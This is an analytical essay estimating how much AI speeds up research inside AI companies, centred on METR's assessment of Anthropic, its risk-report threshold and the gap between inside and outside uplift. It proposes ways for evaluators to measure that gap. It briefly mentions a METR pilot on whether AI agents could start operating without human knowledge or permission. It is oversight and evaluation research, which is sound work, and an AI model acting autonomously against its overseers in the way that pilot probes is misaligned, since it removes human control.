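In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, nostalgebraist raises a more specific challenge. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No coding agent at the time was good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit later, from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. On this view, each company sped up once, and AI assistance need not have played much part in either case.

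In the earlier speedup, Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index started rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A separate Epoch AI analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. A change in training methods can therefore produce a break as large as the one METR found, and the AECI alone is not enough to tell whether a break came from such a change or from AI help with research.

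But pretraining also improved faster in 2026, and a late start on reinforcement learning would not explain that. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. It fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the unreleased November model. A larger model or better data could have contributed as much to this drop as AI-assisted research.

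Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. The same three Sonnet models' AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed the same. At OpenAI, METR found that loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, but capability scores did not accelerate similarly.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old rate, whereas if AI accounts for much of the speedup, better internal models should raise it further. The scores up to November fit a steady rise of about 29 points a year, but AI's contribution to that pace could have grown while the effect of other changes faded. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025 than in October 2026 is consistent with this.

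dprkay raises a more basic worry about the index. Developers choose new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and train models in response to benchmarks, which could make the scores form straight lines even when real progress does not. The error bars are also wide enough that the apparent break could be partly noise. METR itself says that the link between its figures and ability in the wider world is uncertain.

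### The risk report and the dispute over the threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

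METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Even if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, there was a substantial chance that the true figure was above 2, which readers of the public report could not have known.

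Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, nearly four months later.

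METR (2026) had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report. By August, its reviewers had much more internal data and objected instead to what the company told the public.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate is a doubling, most of which it attributes to AI. Anthropic was more cautious in its share sale filing, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

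These positions are closer than they sound. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so Anthropic may already meet that condition if it believes a doubling is imminent. The attribution condition is also fairly easy to meet, because it requires only that automation plausibly play a substantial role. An 80 percent share would be more than enough, and a much smaller one might be enough too.

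The choice of baseline adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warns that this may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company's fastest earlier rate was 20 percent higher than METR's baseline, 1.9x becomes about 1.6x, well short of the threshold. The 1.4x from all developers' models would also fall well short.

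Anthropic may not fall short for long, though. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

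## How far outside estimates are too low

The argument that outside estimates are too low has three premises: company staff have better AI than the public, better AI gives people more uplift, and outside studies test public tools without correcting for the difference. If all three hold, a reader who applies an outside result to an AI company will underestimate how much AI helps there.

The premises are mostly sound for Anthropic in 2026. But the argument also assumes that nothing else inflates outside results, and survey results probably are inflated. If METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace is right, the typical outside survey answer was too low for Anthropic in October 2026 by a factor of 1.4 to 4. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how researchers' labour turns into progress, rather than from evidence about the tools.

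### Better AI inside the companies

Separately from its assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR (2026) evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, basing this mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun test and information from Anthropic. METR had reached this view by September 23, but its summary came out on November 9, so outsiders learned of the improvement nearly seven weeks later.

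The premise that staff have better models than the public is weaker for companies other than Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI*, which describes April 2026, raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models were better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, a programmer with a Claude subscription could have had better help than OpenAI's own staff, and an outside study of Claude users would have overestimated the uplift at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's staff may also mostly use Anthropic's models, under a deal for computing power, though this is speculation.

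Even when internal models are ahead of public ones, the lead can be modest. According to a guess in the same April account, the best public models could complete tasks a bit over an hour long 80 percent of the time, and the best internal models could complete tasks a bit under two hours long at the same rate.

### More uplift from better AI

The most direct evidence that a better model raises uplift is METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6 on one task that suits AI well. If half of a researcher's hours go to such tasks and the newer model doesn't help with the rest, the whole week's work goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Hua's comparison of routine code changes by developers who upgraded their models found no clear gain.

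Slow steps elsewhere can shrink the benefit further. Suppose a research cycle takes 24 working hours: eight to write the code, eight to run the experiment and eight waiting for a manager to decide what to try next. A public model cuts the coding to two hours, so the cycle takes 18 hours and is 1.33 times as fast. An internal model that codes twice as fast as the public one cuts the cycle to 17 hours, which is 1.41 times as fast as the original and 6 percent faster than with the public model. Researchers can fill the waiting time with other projects, but only while chips are free to run them.

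Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered what would happen if cognitive labour became abundant. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research with the same kind of function that Kwa used for code and other work. Here the two inputs are labour, L, and computing power for research, K:

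R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. In the table below, γ is 0.45, which is Greenblatt's value, and computing power stays constant while AI multiplies labour.

| σ | Research output with 2x labour | With 4x labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46x | 2.14x | No limit |
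| 0.5 | 1.38x | 1.70x | 2.22x |
| 0.2 | 1.20x | 1.22x | 1.22x |

At σ = 0.2, a company whose internal tools give its staff a 4x uplift instead of 2x produces less than 2 percent more research. Its researcher uplift would still be 4x, because that figure measures only what AI adds to labour. Scarce computing power therefore weakens the premise more as a claim about how fast models improve than as a claim about how much AI helps researchers.

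The most extreme case fits badly with the inside evidence. If algorithms can improve at most 1.22x as fast, and computing power for training grows as before, overall progress can speed up by no more than about 1.15x. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7x. Greenblatt also expects σ to be closer to 1, at least when labour increases by less than about 30x.

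### Corrections that outsiders already make

Most outside studies don't correct for internal tools because they set out to measure what public tools do. Some outside estimates do try to allow for the difference. For example, Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x in April was for Anthropic's staff using Mythos Preview. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts AI progress from the uplift of engineers at the leading AI companies, not of programmers in general.

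These estimates still seem to have been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. Todd estimated about 1.2x in the spring, assuming a researcher uplift of 1.6x, and had heard a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Kokotajlo. Compared with 1.7x, Greenblatt's range is too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. In November, Lifland and colleagues called the new figure very unexpected. The most bullish of them had given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027.

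These forecasters got the answer wrong even though they knew that Anthropic had a stronger internal model. They discounted its staff's reports for reasons that seemed good at the time, but they could have paid more attention to Anthropic's later publications. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

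The forecasters may also have been right. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone has raised the pace by only about 1.2x, which is what Todd and Greenblatt expected.

Outside programmers may also overestimate their own uplift, which can hide the effect of the company's better tools. Suppose they report an uplift of 2x but actually get 1.33x, which would match the overestimate in METR's first trial. If company staff get 1.5 times that actual uplift because they have better AI, their true uplift is 2x, and the uncorrected outside figure happens to be right for the company.

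### Five factors in the gap

The difference between an inside and an outside figure for the same month can be written as a product:

inside uplift ÷ outside uplift = model × scaffold × compute × people and tasks × measurement error

Each factor is the ratio that would remain if everything else were equal. A model factor of 1.3, for example, means the internal model alone would raise uplift by 30 percent. The factors interact, so the split is approximate.

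The model factor has the best evidence. The 1.8x from METR's pilot becomes about 1.3x for the mixed job described above. The pilot compared roughly the right models, since Fable 5 is similar in ability to the Mythos Preview that staff were using in the spring, when Opus 4.6 was a recent public model. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggest a larger factor of 1.6, with the mean answer rising from 2.5x with Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos Preview, but the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

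The evidence on scaffolds and inference compute consists of benchmark comparisons and examples of impressive projects, with no measurements of uplift. Both factors are probably above 1. Wildeford's 10,000x advantage in computing power, even if accurate, can't serve as the compute factor, because nobody thinks 10,000 times the computing power makes a researcher 10,000 times as productive.

Individual results can vary widely with the person and the task. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, even though the staff worked at the same organisation and used the same coding agent in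 the same month.

Averages across a whole company vary much less than that, but the direction of the factor isn't obvious. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains, which suggests that AI company staff would get more out of the same tools. But in early 2026, Anthropic's 16 respondents reported a median of 2x with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. Although they had their own scaffolds and computing power, they reported no larger gain than METR's outside respondents did at about the same time. Sixteen answers to a differently worded question are too weak to settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that a company's advantages other than its models add a lot.

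The last factor, measurement error, is the ratio of how much company staff overstate their gains to how much outside respondents do. If both groups overstate their gains by half, the errors cancel and the factor is 1. It is above 1 only if company staff overstate more.

If, for illustration, the model factor is 1.3, the factors for people and error are both 1, and the factors for scaffold and compute are each between 1 and 1.3, the inside figure would be 1.3 to 2.2 times the outside one. Some evidence supports the lower end. The upper end depends on the 1.3 limit for scaffold and compute, which seemed reasonable, but nobody has measured either factor.

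### The cost of a release lag

METR's survey offers another way to estimate the model factor. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a month. If company staff are three months ahead of the public on that trend, they have this uplift when the public has 2x:

2 × (2 / 1.3)^(3/12) ≈ 2.2

The outside figure would be too low by a factor of only 1.11. This calculation doesn't require respondents to be right about their level of uplift, because overstating it by the same factor in both years wouldn't change the growth rate.

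The trend could have a different shape. Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. In METR's survey this grew from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. The table shows what each assumption implies for staff using unreleased models when public tools give an uplift of 2x. These figures are illustrative, since each trend is based on at most two data points.

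| Time ahead | If uplift grows 3.7 percent a month | If uplift minus 1 doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2x | 2.4x |
| 6 months | 2.5x | 2.8x |
| 9 months | 2.8x | 3.5x |

The longer periods matter because an outside study is usually out of date as well. If a study tested tools that are now six months old, and a company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, the study is nine months behind what the company has. Six of those months come from the study's age, so most of the delay would remain even if the company released its models immediately.

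The same lag makes outside estimates much less accurate if uplift jumps from one model to the next. If the best public model gives 2x and company staff get a new one that gives 3.2x, outside figures are too low by a factor of 1.6, rather than 1.11, until the public gets the new model. That jump is like the rise in mean answers between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A study that starts the day after the public release would find no gap from the new model.

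Jumps in uplift don't always leave outsiders further behind on average than steady growth does. If a new model arrives every six months and raises uplift by a factor of 1.24, long-run growth is still 3.7 percent a month. With a three-month release lag, outsiders are behind by a factor of 1.24 half the time and level the other half, so the average gap is 1.11, the same as under steady growth. The lag leaves outsiders further behind when a jump is well above the trend, as Mythos Preview may have been.

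### Comparing like with like

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x, which is 2 to 2.9 times the value uplifts of 1.4x to 2x that METR's outside respondents reported. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, which is speed uplift. If so, the closer comparison is with the 3x speed uplift that METR's own respondents reported.

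The gap between 4x and 3x is a factor of 1.33. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, switching from value to speed removes 58 percent of the gap for the outside figure of 2x and 73 percent for 1.4x. The remaining factor of 1.33 is about what the stronger model alone would add in the mixed job above, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

Anthropic's question covered only core projects, though, so it wasn't purely about speed. If the 4x is about halfway between measuring speed and measuring value, the comparable outside figure is about 2.4x, which leaves a gap of about 1.6x.

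The 3x speed figure is also less reliable than the value figures. METR dropped ten low-quality responses, and notes that the median for speed, unlike most of its main results, can change depending on how strictly it filters responses. The 3x is also a median, while Anthropic's 4x is a geometric mean.

Guesses about the same staff with the same tools can differ by more than this. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic in April at about 1.6x, defined the same way as researcher uplift, and suggests that the same people might answer 3x to 20x if asked about speed uplift. So the choice of question alone could change the answer by a factor of 2 to 12, far more than any of the estimated differences in tools.

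### From researcher uplift to overall progress

Greenblatt's formula for Redwood Research converts researcher uplift, U, into the speed at which a company's models improve. The first step gives the speed of algorithmic progress, A, where K is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases:

A = U^0.55 × K^0.45

AI doesn't give researchers more chips, so K is 1 and only the first term matters. The second step allows for the part of progress that comes from larger training runs, which Greenblatt puts at a third:

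P = 2/3 × A + 1/3

P is the overall progress speedup.

| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 2x | 1.46x | 1.31x |
| 4x | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| 5.3x | 2.50x | 2.00x |
| 10x | 3.55x | 2.70x |

Converting researcher uplift into overall progress shrinks errors. An outsider who believes researcher uplift is 2x when it is really 4x underestimates uplift by a factor of 2, but underestimates progress by a factor of only about 1.35. Anyone who skips the conversion and treats a 2x researcher uplift as 2x progress overestimates the speedup by about half. That overestimate may be larger than the original underestimate.

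Kwa uses the same exponent as Greenblatt but says that a doubling would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, where Greenblatt says 5.3x. Kwa's figure is lower because it is for doubling the speed of algorithmic improvement, not overall progress. At 3.5x, overall progress is only about 1.67 times as fast, because training runs still grow at the same rate. Anthropic's threshold is about overall progress, so 5.3x is the more relevant figure if Greenblatt's constants are right.

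Those constants are uncertain. Greenblatt finds exponents on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A researcher uplift of 4x speeds up overall progress by 1.34x with an exponent of 0.3 and by 2.09x with 0.7. That range is wider than the difference between the speedups from 2x and 4x uplift at the preferred exponent. An outsider who knew exactly how much AI helped Anthropic's researchers could still be unsure whether the company had crossed its threshold.

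### From doubled progress back to researcher uplift

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused the speedup, Cotra estimates that the research uplift must be about 10x, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

If training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5x to 3x, then widens it to 2x to 3x because both the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, the exponent on labour is 0.5, so labour has to rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or 4x to 9x.

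The third step raises this to about 10x. Algorithmic improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power was enough to keep the pace steady despite this. Sustaining a doubled pace requires faster growth in labour, but the human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising. After months at the new pace, maintaining it therefore takes more uplift than reaching it did.

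Greenblatt's formula leaves out this last effect on purpose and gives the immediate effect of an increase in labour, before research gets harder. The two calculations therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, because 5.3x is roughly what it takes to start a doubling and 10x is what it takes to keep one going for most of a year.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. In every row, algorithms account for two thirds of progress. The 1.7x figure is Lifland and colleagues' estimate of how much AI alone has sped up progress.

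| Assumptions | Researcher uplift implied |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up progress 1.7x; exponent of 0.55 | 3.7x |
| AI speeds up progress 2x; exponent of 0.55 | 5.3x |
| AI speeds up progress 2x; exponent of 0.5 | 6.3x |
| The same, with research getting harder (Cotra) | About 10x |
| AI speeds up progress 1.7x; σ = 0.5 between labour and computing power | About 15x |

The exponent adds little, although it looks like the main technical disagreement. Most of the difference between 5.3x and 10x comes from research getting harder, and a good part of the difference from 3.7x comes from whether AI is credited with the whole doubling or 80 percent of it.

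The last row shows why scarce computing power doesn't imply a small gap. If computing power is a tight constraint and Anthropic has sped up anyway, AI must be helping its researchers even more than Cotra thinks. With σ at 0.5, AI couldn't have doubled overall progress, because that would take a 2.5x increase in algorithmic progress and the limit is 2.2x.

Cotra's 10x is close to the 12x from Anthropic's October Slack polls, but the 12x measures speed rather than value. In METR's survey, the median for speed was at least 1.5 times the median for value, and in METR's first trial, people overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 twice gives 5.3, which is what Greenblatt's formula requires for a doubling, so the polls fit either calculation.

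These figures give a rough estimate of how far off the outside survey figure was in October. At 3.7 percent growth a month, the 2x uplift from March would reach about 2.6x by then. Researcher uplift at Anthropic would be 1.4 times that on the assumptions in the first row, twice that on those in the second, and nearly four times that on Cotra's. If the survey respondents overstated their uplift by half, their true uplift was about 1.7x, and that of company staff was 2.2 to 5.8 times as high.

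METR's estimate is the weak point in this comparison. If Anthropic's pace was 1.3 times the old pace instead of 2 times, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, Greenblatt's formula gives a researcher uplift of about 1.7x. The survey's 2.6x would then be too high for Anthropic, even though Anthropic has better models.

### Sources of bias and their sizes

Some of the biases below make outside figures too low and others make inside figures too high, so they don't all affect a comparison of the two in the same direction. The size of each bias is given as a ratio, but the ratios can't simply be multiplied because several of the biases overlap.

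| Source of bias | Direction | Supported size |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker public models | Outside figures too low | 1.8x on one task in METR's pilot, or about 1.3x if such tasks fill half the job |
| Release lag of three months | Outside figures too low | 1.1x to 1.2x on a smooth trend, 1.6x after a large jump (illustrations) |
| Study six months old | Outside figures too low | 1.2x to 1.4x (illustration) |
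| Company scaffolds and context | Outside figures probably too low | No measurement of uplift |
| More inference compute | Outside figures probably too low | No measurement of uplift |
| Developers who refuse or withhold tasks | Outside trials too low | About 1.2x in TFD's reanalysis, possibly much more |
| Different people and tasks | Unclear | 1.5x to 13x among seven METR staff; the effect on averages is unknown |
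| Overestimates in self-reports | Outside and inside surveys both too high | About 1.5x in METR's first trial |
| Speed answers read as value | Inside surveys too high | 1.5x to 2.1x between METR's medians |
| Enthusiasts more likely to answer | Inside and outside surveys probably too high | No measurement |
| Padded code in line counts | Inside estimates from code too high | Up to about 1.35x in researcher uplift, if code is 1.83 times as long |
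| Slow baseline or favourable choice of models | Inside estimates of pace too high | METR's 1.9x falls to 1.4x with all developers' models |
| Researcher uplift read as progress | Progress estimates too high, inside and outside | 1.5x at an uplift of 2x, 2.3x at an uplift of 4x |

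## Which access arrangements could measure the gap

Nobody has measured how much a company's scaffold or extra inference compute adds to uplift, and estimates of the model's contribution rest on a few rough comparisons. Outsiders need some form of access to the companies to measure these effects much better. The five arrangements below are ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

| Arrangement | What it could measure | What the company gives up |
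|---|---|---|
| Same questionnaire inside and outside | The whole gap in reported uplift | Some staff time |
| Outside tests of unreleased models | The lead in ability over public models | Early access to a model |
| Evaluators working inside the company | The pace of progress and how staff use AI | Access to staff and confidential data |
| New model for some teams first | The effect of the model on real work | A delay for the other teams |
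| Same tools for outside researchers | The effects of model, scaffold and compute separately | All three, for outsiders to use |

### The same questionnaire inside and outside

METR has proposed repeating its survey inside the major AI companies, where it considers surveys cheap and straightforward to run. Even with the same wording and date, answers from people inside and outside the companies could differ because of the tools, the people, their tasks, or how much each group overstates its gains.

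Comparing people in the same job would narrow this down. In an invented example, outside researchers report 1.5x and outside engineers 2.5x, while a company's researchers report 1.8x and its engineers 3x. In each job, the company's figure is 1.2 times the outside one. But if researchers make up 45 percent of the outside sample, about their share of the researchers and engineers in METR's survey, and only 20 percent of the company's, the overall averages are 2.05x and 2.76x, a ratio of 1.35.

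To measure how much an internal model adds beyond public ones, a company could ask each person how much more valuable their work is with that model than without AI, and how much more valuable it would be with only the best public model. The ratio of the two answers would still be right if the person overstated both by the same factor. Anthropic meant its March 2026 poll to compare two models but published a result for only one.

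METR also recommends surveying managers, who see what a whole team delivers, including work that gets stuck in review. But few managers have recently seen their team work without AI, so they have to guess too. To keep the comparison fair, managers outside AI companies would have to answer the same question.

METR also suggests asking employers how much money would make up for losing AI tools. An AI company's research leaders could say how much extra budget they would want in return for using only public models for a month. Their answers would put a price on the gap but wouldn't give an uplift figure.

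The main drawback is the time it would take. If the questionnaire took half an hour, 300 employees would spend 150 hours on it. METR would shorten its own version because many respondents complained of fatigue.

Company staff may have a view on what their answers should be, since a high figure could please investors and a low one could suggest that the company is far from the threshold in its safety policy. If outsiders ran the survey and kept the raw answers, they could at least prevent mistakes like the miscounted answer METR found in Anthropic's February risk report.

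### Outside tests of unreleased models

Evaluators can measure an internal model's lead by running the same tests on it and the best public model. METR had the access to do this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used AI, and trends in the pace of progress.

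METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. But any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

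Four competitors let METR, an outsider, use their best models, so an evaluator with similar access could measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The executive summary gives no figure for this lead, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access let METR state limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

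Tests of a single model before release are usually narrower. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay METR, but could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

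Such tests take some of the company's staff time and computing power and add a risk of leaks. Their main weakness as evidence about the gap is that they measure what a model can do, not how much it helps people. An evaluator with only API access also sees the model without the company's code, logs and in-house software. Ten working days may be too short to learn how to get the best out of a new model, which would make its lead look smaller than it is. Testing an early version that the company has since improved would have the same effect.

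Results can also arrive late. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to the Mythos Preview that staff had begun using during the assessment period.

METR could measure uplift as well as ability by repeating its fixed-task pilot with an unreleased model. Half of the participants would get the unreleased model, and the other half would get the best public one. The difference in speed between the two groups would be the unreleased model's effect on that task, relative to the public model.

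### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its staff and non-public data. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the company's pace at about twice the old rate, is the most relevant example. Such evaluators can find out when staff first got each model, how much work they give to agents, and how quickly the company has hired researchers. They can therefore measure the release lag and check whether something other than AI explains a speedup. Separating the effect of the internal model from the effects of the scaffold and inference compute is harder, because staff use all three together.

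Bot Mutiny reports an effort of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Anthropic had to provide free use of its models and the time of about fifteen interviewees, which is a small burden for a large company. The risk that confidential information gets out is a bigger drawback.

The access has since become deeper. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

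Access like this might let METR repeat the analysis it tried on its own staff's coding transcripts. At Anthropic, METR could compare sessions from the weeks before and after staff got a new model. People may give harder tasks to a better model, though, so METR would have to compare similar tasks.

The terms of publication determine how much of this reaches the public. In October 2026, METR published its approach to transparency in such work. That approach allowed METR to disclose the redactions to its November assessment of Anthropic and whether any finding depended significantly on them, so readers know that some evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters.

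METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes significant use of free model access. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

The terms of METR's work varied widely in 2026, even at one company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an agreement that predated the October announcement. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR published it in full.

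| METR's work, by publication date | Evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Could redact its own information or withdraw, but could not block the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model, plus company data | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto |
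| Pace of progress at Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose this |

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves. They could also tell which evaluators do good work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a lenient one.

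Anthropic's redactions left the November assessment well short of that standard. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. One compromise would be to publish rates of progress without the methods behind them. A rival learns much less from knowing that Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before than from knowing what the improvements are. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, but a month later it published benchmark scores for three unreleased models, so it evidently doesn't consider all such figures too sensitive.

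OpenAI made its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The first assessments focus on safeguards and alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They are therefore unlikely to produce an uplift figure for OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

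Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An evaluator studying uplift under the same rule could publish a remark like the Anthropic researcher's about skipped experiments only with the company's confirmation or supporting records.

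### Giving a new model to some teams first

A company could measure what a new model adds by giving it to randomly chosen research teams first. If it has 40 teams, for example, it could give the new model to 20 and have the other 20 use the best public model for six weeks. All the teams would have the same scaffold and computing budget. Managers who don't know which teams had the new model would then score the value of what each team produced.

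Suppose the teams with the new model produce 56 percent more than in the previous six weeks, and the waiting teams produce 20 percent more because the company has improved everyone's scaffold. A before-and-after comparison would credit the model with a 1.56x gain. Dividing 1.56 by 1.20 removes the scaffold's effect and gives 1.3x for the model alone.

This figure measures how much more the internal model helps the company's own staff with their tasks than the public model does. It doesn't include the uplift from public AI. To measure the total uplift, some people would have to work without AI, and METR has suggested randomly selecting some survey respondents to lose access for a month. Many would probably refuse, as some developers did in METR's second trial.

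Fewer people will probably refuse to wait six weeks for a newer model, but teams with urgent projects may press for an exception. Suppose five of the 20 waiting teams get the new model anyway. Leaving them out of the analysis may remove the teams that had the most to gain, so the company should compare the two groups as originally assigned. A true uplift of 1.3x would then appear as about 1.22x (1.3 to the power of 0.75), because a quarter of the waiting group had the model too. The company can correct this back to 1.3x if the model helps those five teams about as much as it helps the others.

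Teams also affect each other's output, an effect statisticians call spillover. A waiting team might ask a colleague with the new model to fix a difficult bug. If such favours raise the waiting teams' output by 8 percent, the measured effect falls from 1.3x to 1.2x. Spillover can also exaggerate the measured effect. The early teams might start so many experiments and submit so much code that the waiting teams must queue for shared chips and reviewers. If this cuts the waiting teams' output by 10 percent, the measured effect rises from 1.3x to 1.44x, even though the company as a whole gains less.

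Fixed quotas for chips and review time would reduce the queues. The company could reduce the favours by drawing lots between whole departments, since people probably help their own department most. But a company with 40 teams might have only eight departments. There are 70 ways to choose four of them, so even if the model had no effect, the four departments that got it would have a 1 in 70 chance of being the top four, and any less clear-cut result would be harder to distinguish from luck.

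Even 40 separate teams make a small sample, because research output varies so much. If each group has n teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the logarithm of the measured effect extends on each side by about

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of a team's output. With s = 0.5, about two thirds of teams produce between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical amount. A measured effect of 1.3x would have an interval from 0.95x to 1.8x, which includes no effect at all.

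Adjusting for each team's earlier output would narrow the interval to between 1.04x and 1.6x, if earlier and later output have a correlation of 0.7. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 1.3x, the company would need about 30 teams in each group with this adjustment and nearly 60 without it. It could also combine results from several launches. Anthropic had three successive unreleased models between August and November 2026, and three experiments with 40 teams each would give 60 results per group, although the same teams would appear more than once.

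While some teams wait for the new model, the company loses the extra work they would have done with it. If the true effect is 1.3x, making half of the teams wait six weeks loses about 12 percent of the company's potential research output over that time, or roughly three and a half working days' worth. A company without enough chips to serve everyone at once would lose almost nothing, because some teams would have to wait anyway and it would only need to choose the order by lot.

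No leading AI company appears to have published such an experiment. When Microsoft introduced coding agents, its engineers chose whether to adopt them, so that was not such an experiment.

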